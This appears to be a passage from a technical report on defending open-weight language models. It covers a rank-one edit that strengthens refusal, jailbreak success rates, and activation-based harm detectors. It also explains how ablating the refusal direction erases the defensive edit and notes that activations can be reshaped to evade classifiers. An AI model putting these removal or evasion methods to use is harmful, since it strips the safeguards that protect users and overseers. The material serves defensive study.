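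If a trusted original is available, defenders can instead compare the weights directly. An exact comparison detects any edit, but it also flags harmless changes such as compression. The scanner is less sensitive to these changes, since compressing Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to 4-bit numbers changed the separation by at most 4.4%. *Watch the Weights* (2025) favours monitoring weights because methods based on activations can find only behaviour that shows up on the prompts someone chose to run.

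### Strengthening refusal with a linear edit

Defenders can also edit the weights to make a model refuse more. Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *Turning the Spell Around*, call their method rank-one safety injection. They estimate a refusal direction ŝ from 50 pairs of harmful and harmless instructions and change every matrix W that writes to the residual stream to

W′ = W + α ŝ w̄ᵀ,

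where w̄ is the average of W's rows and α sets the strength. No further training is needed.

If the original matrix would write the vector y, the edited one writes

y + α × (average entry of y) × ŝ.

If ŝ = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and α = 0.5, the edit adds (0.6, 0.8, 0) to an output of (3, 1, 2), because the output's entries average 2. It subtracts the same vector from (−3, −1, −2), which pushes that output away from refusal. The edit therefore doesn't amplify the refusal signal already in the output, and its formula doesn't guarantee a push in the right direction. In practice, it increased refusals of harmful requests in all nine chat models tested. The table shows percentages before and after the edit for five of them. The last column gives the success rate of jailbreaks from the WildJailbreak collection.

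| Model | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests answered | Successful jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yi 6B | 81.3 → 99.5 | 99.6 → 97.7 | 89.4 → 44.6 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 79.5 → 92.7 | 99.2 → 95.9 | 18.7 → 7.5 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 90.4 → 99.3 | 98.6 → 91.4 | 91.8 → 58.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 95.8 → 100.0 | 100.0 → 99.0 | 90.7 → 36.7 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 98.9 → 100.0 | 100.0 → 99.4 | 81.2 → 43.9 |

The smallest models lost the most helpfulness, and many jailbreaks still worked. The harmless requests came from Alpaca, which is mostly everyday instructions, so the test could miss over-refusal of requests that only sound dangerous. General ability barely changed, with MMLU scores moving by at most 0.6 points, though Qwen2.5 0.5B lost 4.4 points on a test of yes-or-no questions. TruthfulQA scores rose in all nine models, by 0.7 to 2.9 points. Ablation had lowered them in all 13 of Arditi and colleagues'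 models, so this rise is further evidence that refusal and the correction of false premises share some structure.

The method also restored some refusal in four models that developers had fine-tuned to comply with everything. These models refused too rarely to give a useful direction, so the researchers added a system prompt telling them to reject harmful requests while measuring the direction, then ran the edited models without it. Refusals rose from 65.8% to 100% in an 8-billion-weight model and from 23.5% to 46.0% in a 1-billion-weight one. When the researchers measured the direction without the prompt, the edit made three of the four models refuse less. One set of jailbreaks still succeeded against the edited 8-billion-weight model 82.3% of the time, down from 90.3%.

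None of this helps against someone who holds the weights and ablates ŝ. Because ŝ has length 1, (I − ŝŝᵀ)ŝ = 0, and so

(I − ŝŝᵀ)(W + α ŝ w̄ᵀ) = (I − ŝŝᵀ)W.

Ablation deletes the term the defender added, leaving the same matrix it would have produced without that term. Adding the term can make a model safer for people who use it as released, or for customers of a company that hosts it, but it doesn't make the model's safety behavior harder to remove.

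### Detectors that outlast refusal

A detector that reads harm from a model's activations can still work after an edit stops the model from refusing, if the edit leaves the harm signal where the detector reads it. Latent Guard, for example, reads the last token of the request. Harm was still readable there in models that refused much less after fine-tuning on harmless data.

The two models that the scanner missed are promising cases for such a detector. Their harmful and harmless prompts remained more than four standard deviations apart even though they complied with nearly every harmful request. But Messenger estimated a new direction for each edited model, while a detector already in use keeps its old one. If the spread of scores is similar along both directions, then

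separation seen by the old detector ≈ cosine similarity × separation along the new direction.

The old detector would keep most of the available separation on the ablated Gemma, where the cosine is 0.83. On the ablated Llama, where the cosine is 0.55, it would keep only about half of a separation that had already shrunk. An operator who knows about the edit can fit a new detector if harm is still readable somewhere in the model.

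*AASE* (2026), a framework from Google, applies this idea while a model runs. It monitors activations to catch harmful content before the model produces it, and uses similar methods to stop attempts to hijack AI agents and to enforce a company's policies. A detector produces only a score, though, and other software has to block the request, alert a person or suspend the account. Someone who runs the model on their own computer can delete that software or never install it. Building the detector into the weights wouldn't solve this, because the user could edit those too.

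Activation detectors are therefore most useful on hosted models, including those that customers fine-tune. A provider can run the same detector on every customer's version and catch harmful requests that the fine-tuned model no longer refuses. However, Brugere and colleagues cite work showing that activations can be reshaped to evade such classifiers while the model behaves as before. A customer who controls the training examples might manage this, but without seeing the activations or the detector.

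Companies that host other developers' open-weight models could run detectors too. CTC Sentinel argues that these companies are well placed to check on customers who run stripped models at scale. Checks by hosts would cover models too large to run on private hardware, but only if the host wants to prevent misuse. A company whose product is a model that doesn't refuse has little commercial reason to block the same requests with a detector.
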